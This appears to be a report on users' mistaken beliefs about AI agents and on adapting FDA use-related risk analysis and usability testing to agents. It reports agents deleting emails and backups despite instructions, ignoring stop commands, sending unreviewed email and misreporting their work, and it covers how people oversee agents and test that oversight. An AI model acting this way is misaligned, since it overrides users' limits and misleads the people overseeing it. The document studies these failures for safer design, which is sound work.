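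In a laboratory study, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), participants expected an agent to check with them before sending an email. The participants were 20 computer science undergraduates who were new to delegating work to AI agents. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. For one of five tasks, they had it draft and send an email to a professor, and it sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview. They also rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting in each task, on a five-point scale. The email task averaged 4.65, while the other four averaged between 2.40 and 2.85.

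Sending the email was the assignment, and one participant acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send it but still thought a safeguard should have held the message for review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret": the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent went ahead without separate approval. It shows that people can still want a final check after explicitly telling an agent to act. It is slightly weaker evidence that they had expected one, since the students gave their ratings after the event.

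If the agent does not ask first, it can send a message or spend money before the user has considered it. A user who relies on being asked can also come to harm when the agent does ask. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants wrote standing rules for four kinds of action and chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. When asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions (67%), while the group that was asked about every action approved 40%. People may count on their own later judgement as a safeguard and then use it without much care.

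### Whether a stated limit will hold

In most agents, an instruction such as "don't touch the live site" is text that a model reads along with everything else in the conversation, although it feels like a technical restriction. The model may misread the instruction, give other text more weight, or no longer have it. Losing the instruction is more likely in long tasks, because the software condenses earlier parts of the conversation to make room, which is called context compaction.

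Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had spent weeks trying OpenClaw on a test inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it worked well there and gained her trust on small tasks. In February 2026, the agent began deleting email from her real inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the agent had lost the instruction during compaction. Nobody appears to have tested her explanation, but the weeks of trouble-free use had given her some reason to think that a limit that held on small jobs would also hold on a large one.

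In 5 of the 30 episodes in Yan's study of bug reports, the user relied on a written instruction as if software enforced it. In 17, the user had a real control but could not see what it covered. One developer kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, where the documentation said they would apply, but Claude Code loaded those rules only when it opened a file with one particular tool. When it edited files through system commands instead, the rules had no effect, and a corrupted file spread into the project's backups before the developer noticed. In three more episodes, the user understood a control correctly and it failed anyway. Gemini CLI, for example, listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active and then twice deleted a branch of the code. So replacing a written instruction with a real control helps only if the user can see what the control covers and the control works.

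Breaking an explicit instruction is the second-largest category in MANDATE, at 13.0% of instances. The adherence group's overall share fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months of posts, perhaps because models became better at following instructions. Such an improvement could strengthen the mistaken belief, since users would see fewer failures that correct it. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users how they had changed their habits after a failure, the most common remedy was changing the instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies described.

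### What the agent is doing or has done

Users follow an agent's work mainly through what it shows them. If its summary is wrong, they can build on work that doesn't exist or leave damage unrepaired. One Reddit user in the MANDATE collection found that an agent had reported updating 15 files when one of them still lacked the change. The agent had written the new function but never connected it to anything.

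A more harmful case involved Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a description. Wang and colleagues report that its agent wrote a login check with the logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have kept out. Nothing in the building or publishing process caught the error. More than 170 applications went live with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records. The people who published these applications presumably believed the login check worked, though the record does not quote them.

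Users can also think an agent has done less than it has. In one of Yan's cases, part of the Codex software reported an error although another part had already made the change. The message prompted the user to try again, and the second attempt duplicated the work.

People tend to notice problems late. Across the 30 episodes, 9 people noticed a problem during the action, 5 afterwards but before further effects, and 16 only once there was damage. No report described anyone noticing before the action began. Yan's selection partly explains this, because an episode qualified only if it included a consequential action or change of control. If a user spotted the danger early and prevented it, there would have been no episode to reconstruct.

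Many users already distrust what agents tell them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those surveyed, 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% read its logs or displayed reasoning. These checks cover only what the product displays. One interviewee said that when an agent passes work to sub-agents, "you can't really perceive" what instructions the sub-agents are using.

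### Whether "stop" works

People who let an agent run while they watch are relying on being able to interrupt it. For that to work, they must notice the problem in time, the command must reach whatever is running, and the agent must leave things in a sound state when it halts. A chat message saying "stop" works only if the agent processes it and complies, whereas ending the program on the machine that runs it does not depend on the agent complying.

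Yue sent repeated stop commands while the agent was deleting her emails, but the deletions continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, adding that she had to run to her Mac mini, the computer hosting the agent. By the time she ended the process there, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. If she had known that she couldn't stop it from her phone, she might well have stayed at the computer, or not connected her real inbox at all.

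An agent can still put a user's work at risk after it obeys a command to stop. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but then ran a command to reverse its changes, without first checking whether the command would also destroy the user's unsaved work. Across Yan's 30 episodes, people's interventions fully contained the problem in 6, partly contained it in 8, and failed in 8. Nobody tried to intervene in 5, and the outcome is unknown in 3.

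MANDATE has no category for a stop command that fails, probably because it classifies how agents carry out tasks, and stopping is something the user does. The 12 modes cover it, and they also include failures that become visible too late to prevent. Of the 60 incidents where the failure became visible too late, 54 occurred at high autonomy, the largest share for any mode. One of them, the PocketOS deletion, took nine seconds, too little time for a stop button to help. A user who grants that kind of access assuming she can always step in has misjudged the agent's speed as well as its controls.

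### Whether someone can undo an action

People have learned from ordinary software that deletion can be undone. Files go to a recycle bin, documents keep earlier versions, and a backup exists somewhere. Agents often delete files with system commands that bypass the recycle bin, and an agent with enough access can delete the backups too.

Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear a single project's cache, a store of temporary files that the software can rebuild. The agent ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition and bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Wang and colleagues do not report what the user believed about recovery beforehand. We can only infer it from the request, since clearing a cache is about as harmless as a deletion can be and gives no reason to make a backup first.

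Davidov was luckier. Claude Cowork had deleted his wife's photographs with a terminal command, so they were not in the Trash, and neither the Mac's backup system nor standard recovery tools found them. But Apple's support staff pointed him to a feature of its online storage that keeps removed files for 30 days. In both cases, the outcome depended on an arrangement outside the agent that the user had not checked before delegating. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a third case, in which Claude Code removed a website's live infrastructure and its backups during a move between servers.

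An agent's actions can affect people who have no way to undo them. While testing what it could do in a gym's booking system, an agent removed another member from a waiting list, then reported that it could not restore the member's place. Restoring from a backup can also bring the problem back. The developer whose subfolder rules never loaded looked in a backup for a clean copy of the corrupted file and found the same corruption there.

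### Why asking users is not enough

The survey of 73 experienced users suggests that a developer who asks customers what has gone wrong for them would miss many of these beliefs. Mittal and colleagues first asked each participant to describe a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 gave a specific account of a delegation failure, and the answers covered just 14 of the 23 categories. Participants then read short scenarios, each illustrating one category, and said whether the same thing had happened to them. For each of the 23 categories, at least one participant said it had.

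The problems people recalled unaided also bore little relation to those they had experienced, with a rank correlation of −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. For example, excessive flattery or apology had affected 13 of the 16 people who rated it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The number of complaints on Reddit also bore little relation to what people had experienced, with a correlation of 0.03.

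Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated more severe failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. Acting without asking, bypassing security controls and misreporting actions were all rated severe and hard to notice. These ratings are judgements about written scenarios, with 14 to 17 people rating each category. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who only found it plausible, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern. Five of 17 participants said an agent had bypassed a security control, but the true number could be higher because people can't report failures they never noticed.

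People can overstate their understanding of an agent when asked about it directly. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of practitioners said they fully understood how their agents behaved, and only 0.9% said they did not understand at all. Yet almost half of the 18 people interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent. The researchers caution that people usually overestimate their understanding. The survey and interviews involved different people, so the gap does not prove that the survey answers were inflated, but half an hour of questions about what an agent does out of sight could easily lower anyone's confidence.

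Yan's experiment also found that how people felt was only loosely related to how well protected they were. Participants who approved each action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones, compared with 54% when a model screened actions first and 40% when participants wrote their own rules. Yet ratings of control and understanding did not differ reliably between the self-written rules and either of the other designs. Some people in the self-written group joined later without random assignment, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable. Neither study asked people what a particular agent could do and then checked their answers against its actual permissions.

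## Listing likely use errors before any test

Customers cannot report misunderstandings they never noticed, so an agent's developer has to anticipate many of them. Device makers do this with a use-related risk analysis. Under FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), a draft guidance for drugs and for products that combine a drug with a device, the maker works from the user's tasks to errors, harms, critical tasks and risk controls, then plans how to evaluate those controls. The maker updates the analysis whenever the design changes or a new risk appears. FDA's current template for devices is a nine-column table that follows the same order.

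Suppose the manager whose agent cancelled Thursday's meeting works at an architecture practice with 12 staff. The agent can read and send email from her account, edit the firm's calendars, and open, change, share or delete anything on its shared drive. The firm and the entries in its risk table are fictional.

### Who uses the agent, and where

The analysis starts with users and settings because they change how dangerous a task is. The FDA describes two hypothetical products that inject a prefilled drug. Nurses use one, a syringe of a familiar design, in ordinary clinics. Members of the public use the other, an auto-injector, in noisy, stressful emergencies. The FDA wants to see a test with users for the auto-injector but not for the syringe.

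At the architecture practice, the manager delegates work from her phone between site visits. The office administrator connected the accounts, so the manager has never seen the screens that control what the agent can access. Both are users. The team also records a junior architect who is not a user, because the agent can move her appointments and its mistakes can harm her.

The conditions to record for a device include poor light, noise and rooms full of similar equipment. Those for this agent include a small screen that cuts off a long list of recipients, and times when the agent works while the manager is in a meeting.

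### What the user must perceive, understand and do

The FDA illustrates task analysis with a hand-held blood glucose meter, breaking its use into seven tasks. The user inserts a test strip, lances a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do next. For each task, the analyst asks what the user has to perceive, understand and physically do, and how each could go wrong. The user might fail to see the number, misunderstand what it means, or insert the strip incorrectly. Supervising an agent consists almost entirely of reading, interpreting and deciding, like the last three tasks.

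*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that suits this kind of analysis. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to his calendar. His calendar agent finds that it clashes with a work meeting and asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock. He agrees, and the agent discloses the appointment when it emails his colleagues about the change.

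To answer the agent safely, he had to perceive that an email would follow, understand that the agent might draw on the private entry when writing it, and then refuse or ask to see the text. But the agent had asked only about the move. An analyst who asked what the user had to perceive could find this problem before anyone used the agent.

The simplest error is omission, where the user does not do the task at all. Someone who skips a step with a glucose meter will probably get no reading, but if the manager skips her review of a plan, the agent may carry it out anyway. In its draft, the FDA also asks makers to list knowledge tasks, which depend on information in the labelling. For the office agent, one would be knowing how long a permission lasts.

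### The office agent's table

The FDA lets each manufacturer choose its own severity scale. Its December 2022 draft on marketing submissions recommends describing each level, and mentions a five-level scale as an example. A scale for the architecture practice might run as follows:

1. Someone loses a few minutes.
2. The firm can put things right within a day, and nobody outside it notices.
3. An outsider bears a cost, or the firm can repair only part of the damage.
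4. The harm is substantial and permanent, such as lost records or a disclosed secret.
5. The harm threatens someone's safety or the firm's survival.

Any task with a possible harm at level 3 or above counts as critical.

| User's task | Possible use error | Cause | Harm | Severity | Risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect accounts | Connects the whole shared drive for a job that needs one folder | The screen offers the drive as a single choice | The agent attaches the payroll file to a client's email | 4 | Connect no folders until the user picks them |
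| Set permissions | Allows sending for one job and leaves it on | The setting does not show how long it lasts | Weeks later, clients receive messages nobody reviewed | 3 | End the permission with the job |
| State the task | Types "Sort out Thursday's meeting", wanting a draft | Nothing shows which reading the agent will act on | The agent cancels a meeting with two clients | 3 | Show the intended action and recipients first |
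| Review the plan | Accepts "delete 214 old files" without seeing that it includes signed drawings | The plan gives a number and no names | The firm loses its only copies | 4 | Move files to a recoverable folder instead |
| Approve | Agrees to move a meeting, unaware that an email will follow | One button covers two actions | Colleagues learn of a private medical appointment | 4 | Ask about the email separately and show its text |
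| Monitor | Misses a warning while the agent rearranges site visits | Warnings appear only on her desktop computer | Contractors arrive on the wrong day | 3 | Pause until she answers on her phone |
| Stop | Closes the app, thinking this stops the agent | The agent runs on a server | It continues to email clients | 3 | Add a stop button that ends the run and confirms it |
| Check the result | Believes a report that the agent booked a room | Successful and failed bookings look alike in the report | Staff have to find another room | 2 | Link the report to the booking |

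Most of the causes are versions of the mistaken beliefs that recur in published cases. The controls are first suggestions that a developer would still have to compare with alternatives.

The FDA's template has a separate column for the hazardous situation, meaning the circumstances that expose someone to the hazard. In the first row, the hazardous situation is the agent's access to the payroll file, and the harm comes when a client reads the file. The distinction is useful because the access could last for months before any harm occurs. The template's last column gives the test for each control. To test the stop button, the developer might have participants halt an agent while it is sending email. To test the permission setting, the developer might ask them how long the permission lasts.

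A full analysis would list several errors for each task, and the worst would decide whether the task was critical. Checking the result looks minor in the table because the error listed there concerns a room. If the manager wrongly believed that the agent had sent a builder the corrected drawing of a load-bearing wall, the same task would reach level 5. Non-critical tasks stay in the table. Anthony Maiorana of the FDA told the July 2026 town hall that the analysis should assess every user task, and called it a "living document".

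### How permanence and outsiders raise severity

The manager's instruction about Thursday's meeting could have caused different levels of harm. If the agent had only drafted a message she didn't want, she would have lost a minute (level 1). If it had moved a meeting among colleagues, they could have moved it back (level 2). It actually cancelled a meeting with clients, who had already rearranged their day by the time she apologised (level 3). If the email had also quoted another client's fees, she could not have undone the disclosure (level 4). Her mistake is the same in all four cases, but its severity depends on what the agent can do with it, so the developer cannot judge severity from the user's action alone.

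The FDA already considers permanence when it classifies injuries from medical devices. Its 2022 draft counts an injury as serious if it threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs treatment to prevent it, and defines "permanent" as irreversible. For an office agent, the corresponding question is whether someone can restore the file, recover the money or withdraw the message before anyone reads it.

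Device makers also count harm to people who don't operate the device, since the patient on an infusion pump is seldom the person who programs it. Doshi and colleagues extend this to agents using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk industries for finding hazards in how the parts of a system interact. They list everyone with a stake in the calendar agent, including the other people at the meeting, identify what each of them values, and treat its loss as a harm to prevent. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt notice of changes, so a control that blocked every email would protect the user but harm the attendees.

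Harm to outsiders also deserves a high rating because they are less able to prevent it, though this reason comes from reasoning about agents and not from an FDA rule. The two clients did not choose the agent, could not see its plan and could not stop it. The manager might catch an error that affects her own calendar, but the clients could only respond after the email arrived.

Repetition can also raise severity. In its draft, the FDA asks makers to consider the harm from an error that happens once and from the same error repeated in later uses, because one wrong dose may do little harm while a series of them does a lot. An agent can repeat the effects of an error that the user made only once. If the manager leaves permission to send email switched on, it applies to every later job, so the developer should rate that row by the harm that could accumulate over months.

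### Why severity counts for more than probability

The office table shows why the FDA relies on severity to decide which tasks are critical. Suppose the developer ranked errors by multiplying severity by estimated frequency. Two engineers who have never watched anyone use the agent estimate how often users will overlook an important file in a plan. One guesses one plan in 100, and the other guesses one in 10,000. Their scores differ by a factor of 100, so a guess would decide whether the lost drawings ranked near the top or bottom of the list. The team can judge severity with much more confidence by checking whether the agent's delete command is permanent and whether the firm keeps backups.

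Ranking by severity alone gives the developer little help in choosing which tasks to work on first, because seven of the eight tasks in the table are critical. It can also give a very rare error the same rank as a slip that users make every day. Once testers have watched people use the agent, the developer can reasonably order the work by observed frequency, as long as a low frequency doesn't remove a critical task from the list.

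The level of harm that makes a task critical is also a choice. For products that combine a drug with a device, the FDA treats a task as critical if it could cause any harm, not only serious harm, and it counts compromised medical care as harm. Under that stricter rule, even the eighth task might be critical because of the unbooked meeting room.

### Where the entries come from

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team takes each step of use and asks what could go wrong. Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from a harm back to its possible causes. The team might start with a client receiving another client's fee proposal. The agent must have had access to both clients' folders, and either the manager approved the message without opening the attachment or a standing permission let the agent send it without asking her. Working backwards shows how errors in separate rows of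 the table combine.

For both methods, the FDA recommends a mixed team, which might include a device user, a design engineer and a human factors specialist. It also warns that both methods depend on what the team can deduce, and that use errors often surprise analysts.

Expert reviewers judge a product from experience. Several reviewers are likely to find more problems than one, though that does not mean their predictions are accurate. For the office agent, a useful reviewer would be an administrator who has set up similar tools at several small firms, because she will have seen which permissions people grant without reading them. In a related method, heuristic analysis, specialists compare the interface with established design principles.

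Developers can also watch people use existing products at their own workplace, or interview them. The FDA notes that people may talk more freely alone than in a group. Staff at the practice might admit in private that they approve requests without reading them, but are less likely to say so in front of the manager. Since people recall few agent failures unprompted, the interviewer should describe particular failures and ask whether they have happened.

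The last source is known problems with similar products. The FDA points manufacturers to complaint files, training and sales staff, journal articles and public databases, including its own adverse-event database, MAUDE.

In *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring*, Noh, Kim and colleagues (2026) used MAUDE to prepare a test of a patch that measures blood flow. They searched reports from 2021 to 2023 under the FDA's product code for that class of device and listed 14 events. Most concerned equipment, such as loose cables and patches that tore the skin. In one of the few that described an operator's mistake, someone accidentally put a monitor into "Demo Mode". Nobody noticed the message on the screen, and staff went on treating the patient under simulation settings. An agent's user could make the reverse mistake and believe the agent was working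 on a practice copy when it was changing live files.

The researchers used these hazards to write nine test scenarios containing 49 tasks. They marked tasks with a severity of 3 or more as critical, which covered two whole scenarios and four other tasks. In the test, several of the 15 anaesthesiologists connected a probe incorrectly out of habit from other devices. That error does not appear in any of the 14 events, but the researchers had marked connecting the probes as critical, so they were watching for mistakes at that point. They would have had less reason to look there if they had built their list only from past reports.

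### What incident records can supply for agents

None of the sources available for agents is equivalent to MAUDE, but a specialised catalogue now serves part of the same purpose. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and merged duplicates to leave 487 records, each with a supporting source and quotation. General repositories cover a wider range of harms, but their standard fields do not consistently record the agent's role, its tools, its autonomy and what its safeguards did.

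The registry's most useful records for listing use errors are the 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which involved real harm. Only 5 of the 285 records from security disclosures and research demonstrations did. Security tests are an even poorer source of everyday mistakes. For example, an attacker triggers all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a test set for agents, according to the registry's analysis.

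These records can suggest rows for the table, but they leave important columns blank. Kumar and colleagues left tool privileges and financial losses out of their analysis because too few records included them. A developer needs information about privileges to judge the agent's scope and about losses to judge severity. The fields Kumar and colleagues describe also don't cover what the user expected to happen.

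The registry also cannot supply the missing probabilities, because it does not record how many agents are in use or how many tasks they complete without trouble. Among generative systems where the agent itself acted, 54% of records on fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% for systems that wait for approval. This difference is weak evidence for approval prompts, because the records on systems that wait for approval are almost all security disclosures and demonstrations, with just one attack seen in the wild and one failure without an attacker. The developer of an office agent that asks before sending will therefore find very few precedents in the registry.

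*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains why causes are hard to recover from public reports. People report to incident databases voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material, such as the agent's written reasoning. To find the cause, an investigator would need activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used. For the manager's cancelled meeting, the log would show whether the agent considered sending a draft, and the permission history would show when she allowed it to send mail. Neither would show what she expected, so the investigator would have to ask her.

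An agent's developer may already have logs and support tickets for its product, which would make it better placed than outside researchers to list likely use errors. These records are the closest equivalent to a device maker's complaint files, but using them raises privacy questions that a public database avoids by leaving such material out.

### Whether open-ended use defeats the list

The FDA's draft calls for a comprehensive list of tasks, but nobody could write one for the manager's agent. A glucose meter does one job, whereas the manager can ask her agent to arrange a site visit, chase an invoice or compare two builders' quotes, and next week she may ask for something its developer never considered.

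Doshi and colleagues largely concede the point. They limit their method to agents built for a particular task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent. Mittal and colleagues trace the problem to delegation itself, because a user who delegates a task also lets the agent decide how to do it.

One reply is that the analysis lists the user's tasks, and these are few. Whatever the manager wants done, she goes through some or all of the same eight tasks. This reading fits the FDA's revised guidance, which, according to Research Collective, defines a task as one or more user interactions with a device to achieve a desired result. That definition leaves out the steps an agent takes by itself.

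The Reddit study gives the reply some support. When Mittal and colleagues searched beyond their first set of failure reports, they added only six categories. They continued with larger samples, including one of 16,350 posts, until a search produced no new category. So the kinds of failure seem limited even though people delegate all sorts of work. This evidence is weaker for office work than for programming because of where the posts came from. The language model that searched the posts also had the existing categories in its instructions, which may have made it less likely to propose new ones.

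The reply works better for listing errors than for rating them. "State the task" is a single row, but its errors can differ in severity, since one ambiguous sentence could lead to an unwanted draft or to a builder working from the wrong drawing. The developer can therefore rate each error against the actions the agent can take, whatever the manager asked for. The office agent has about six that matter: emailing colleagues, emailing outsiders, changing a calendar, editing a file, sharing a file and deleting one. Eight user tasks and six actions give 48 combinations, about as many as the tasks in the ultrasound study, and a team could work through them all.

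That number leaves out combinations of actions. In the calendar case, reading an appointment and sending an email were both ordinary steps, and the harm came from doing one after the other. Six actions make 15 pairs, not counting different orders or longer sequences. The count also works only if the agent has a fixed set of tools. If the developer adds a web browser or a command line, the agent can do much of what a person can do at a computer, and the list of actions becomes as open-ended as the list of requests. The developer can still list the ways users might fail to supervise such an agent, but it has no good basis for rating the worst result below the top of the scale unless it restricts what the agent can do.

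A user task such as "review the plan" can also require different knowledge depending on the work delegated to the agent. The manager can quickly judge a plan to move a meeting, but she may not know enough to spot a mistake in a plan to file the firm's tax return. The developer therefore has to choose which kinds of work to include and write a separate entry for each kind that requires different knowledge.

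*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, developers cannot be highly confident that they have found every significant risk. For an agent with a browser, even a systematic method cannot justify that confidence, because part of the list of possible use errors is endless. An incomplete analysis can still be worth doing. The paper cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate concerns the service's reliability, so it is only indirect evidence that the analysis would be worth doing for use errors.

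For the office agent, the developer can analyse the eight supervisory tasks in full, restrict the agent to its six actions, and choose a few common kinds of work to examine in detail. If customers start using the agent to file tax returns, the developer needs to return to the table and ask what customers must understand before they approve a return.

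## Formative evaluation: finding misunderstandings during design

The office agent's risk table contains only the errors the team thought of. In formative evaluation, the team looks for others by watching people who resemble the eventual users try an unfinished product. The FDA's 2016 guidance describes a cycle of testing and redesign that continues until the product is ready for its final test, since flaws are easier and cheaper to fix before then. A round can cover a sketch of one screen or a working prototype, and the number of participants depends on what the team needs to learn.

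### Four methods and what each reveals

In a cognitive walk-through, a tester guides someone through the product step by step and asks what they are thinking and what they find difficult. For the office agent, the tester might show the manager a sketch of the permission screen and ask what "allow sending" covers. The tester can learn how people interpret labels without working software, but not whether the manager would read the screen unprompted.

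When participants think aloud, they say what is going through their minds as they work, which can expose a false belief before it causes trouble. If the manager says "now it'll show me the email", the tester learns what she expects, whatever the agent does next. But talking can also change how people behave, because someone who has to explain each click may read more carefully than usual. The FDA accepts thinking aloud in formative evaluation but rules it out in validation testing because it does not reflect actual use.

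In simulated use, people carry out a realistic task under artificial conditions. A device maker might leave the device unpowered or use a manikin in place of a patient. Testers watch for errors, hesitation and confusion, and the FDA suggests automated recording when interactions are subtle, complex or fast, as many of an agent's are. But behaviour can be hard to interpret, since a manager who approves a plan in two seconds may have understood it at once or may not have read it.

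Testers can settle such questions by interviewing participants after the task, but only for events the participants noticed. Because people recall few agent failures unaided, testers can prompt them with short scenarios like those of Mittal and colleagues. They should save these scenarios for the end of the session to avoid telling participants what to look for.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, combined three of these methods. Twelve people used Magentic-UI, a research agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once, thought aloud, and answered questions afterwards. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong result. In another task, a participant ordering a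 pizza believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed two. An interview alone would have missed this error because the participant hadn't noticed it.

All 12 participants worked for a large technology firm and already knew about agents. The FDA lets a company's own employees take part at this stage, but warns that their performance can be misleading if they are unlike the intended users or know the product. People this familiar with agents would probably catch more errors than the architecture practice's manager.

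Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then redesigned the display and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The redesign would have looked successful if the team had measured only speed.

### Adapting the methods to an agent

An agent acts on accounts and files, so testers need accounts and files that it can safely damage. Pochampally and colleagues gave OpenClaw a test email account and folders of invented tuition statements, meeting notes and internship offers. The agent actually sent messages and wrote files. A sandbox for the architecture practice would need a calendar with client meetings and a private appointment, a shared drive with signed drawings among old files, and email addresses that all deliver to the testers.

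The test account should also be about as large and untidy as a real one. Testers with 40 sample emails would probably miss the failure that Summer Yue encountered only after moving from a test inbox to her real one.

Participants working with invented data may be careless because the files aren't theirs, or unusually careful because someone is watching. The FDA warns about the second effect. Pochampally and colleagues argue that their students would have objected even more strongly to an unreviewed email sent from a real account. That is plausible, but people who object more strongly may not check more carefully.

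A team can also test people's decisions without a live agent. Yan's experiment on permissions used a scripted assistant and took each participant about 15 minutes. Everyone read the same action descriptions, so the groups differed only in which actions the assistant asked about, carried out or blocked. But the instructions described the job as making decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Someone with that job pays more attention than a manager who has delegated a task to do something else. Running several tasks at once, as in the Magentic-UI study, comes closer to the manager's situation.

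**Predicting the next action.** The tester pauses the agent before it acts and asks the participant what the agent will do next and who will be affected. Asking twice helps, first with the agent's plan hidden and then with it visible. A wrong first answer reveals a false belief, and if the second is also wrong, seeing the plan didn't correct it.

Participants must be free to say they have no idea, because a tester who insists on a prediction may record a belief that the person made up on the spot. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often didn't mention the brand until they saw the agent going against their preference. Asking for predictions also puts people on their guard, so some tasks should run without interruption.

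A **planted fault** is an agent error or overstep that testers arrange in advance to see whether the user notices and responds. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) shows why testers can't simply ask people how closely they were checking. In its first study, 12 people could describe times when they had overseen an AI less, but they didn't necessarily recognise this at the time. In the second, 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent whose output was correct, silently flawed or visibly failing, while researchers recorded their actions and where they looked.

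Those three conditions also suit tests of an office agent. A booking that ends in an error message tests whether participants know how to recover. A report that nine attendees were notified, when the agent wrote to only eight, tests whether participants check the agent's work. Some tasks should contain no fault, because participants who find one in every task will start looking for them.

Real agents vary from run to run, so a fault may not appear when testers need it. Testers can instead script the agent's responses or have a hidden person play the agent, an old technique called Wizard of Oz. Researchers once used this technique because agents could not yet be built, but its main use now would be to give every participant the same fault at the same moment.

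**Comparing authorisation with action.** Before the agent starts, participants write down what they have authorised it to do, and testers later compare this with the log. They write it down beforehand because seeing the result may change their view of what they allowed. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A test needs to separate these too, and to record what happened.

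Different mismatches point to different problems. If the settings allowed an action the participant had not authorised, she probably misjudged the agent's scope. If the agent did something the settings should have blocked, it malfunctioned, and clearer wording won't help. If she authorised something the agent never did, the tester should ask whether she thinks it is done.

### High usability scores and wrong mental models

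Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents. One was OpenAI's Operator and the other was Manus, a general-purpose agent that controls its own computer and shows a running log of its work. All 31 were new to agents, though most used chatbots often. In one-hour video sessions, each person did two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They thought aloud, and the interviewer occasionally asked what was happening and what they expected next.

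After each task, participants filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Average scores ran from 69.2 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making slides with Manus. The other four combinations of task and agent scored between 70 and 90, which the researchers class as good to excellent. Yet the same sessions revealed five barriers to using the agents well:

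1. The agents' abilities and behaviour did not match what people expected. Some participants hesitated over every prompt because they couldn't tell how much work it would set off.
2. The agents presumed trust that they had not earned. Operator asked people to sign in to Google before it had shown them any slides.
3. The agents did not adapt to different ways of working. Some participants wanted to shape each slide, while others wanted only the finished deck.
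4. Communication took too much effort. People struggled to put all their preferences into a prompt, and Manus then produced more text than they could follow.
5. The agents did not recognise their own limits. Operator got stuck on slide-making websites and kept trying.

One misunderstanding was about taking control of the agent's computer. Both agents had a "Take Over" button that let the user do this temporarily, for example to enter a password. When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in, she thought she had to make the slides herself and said, "you're throwing the job back at me". Another participant wanted a pause button in case the agent went wrong, and may not have realised that taking over would let them intervene.

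Participants could make mistakes like these and still give high scores because the questionnaire measures how usable people find a product and doesn't test whether they know what the agent can do. The researchers had also picked tasks they knew were feasible, and they suggest that novelty explains some of the enthusiasm. Several participants ignored the logs and judged the agent by its final output. But the quality of the output doesn't fully explain the scores, since almost nobody was ready to present the slides from the top-rated combination without editing them.

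Participants also excused the agents' failures. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, and when Operator froze without a message, many did not notice that anything had gone wrong. They blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. "I didn't realize it was failing," said one, who attributed this to not knowing the platform. People who blame themselves for a failure have little reason to rate the product lower, so a developer could take the scores as approval of screens that misled users.

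The study is a limited guide to harm. Its tasks produced an itinerary, a slide deck and a budget, so it reveals little about what people expect when an agent can send or delete things. All the participants were in the United States, and for most of the barriers the study provides quotations but not the number of people who met each one. OpenAI has since merged Operator into another product, so some of the specific faults in the study may be gone.

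### Regret about a competent email

In the delegation-regret study by Pochampally and colleagues, OpenClaw sent an email that nobody had reviewed, a kind of action that those tasks left out. The researchers chose five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and whether the user could reverse the result. All 20 computer science students did the tasks in the same order. After each one, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, three of which appear here.

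| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
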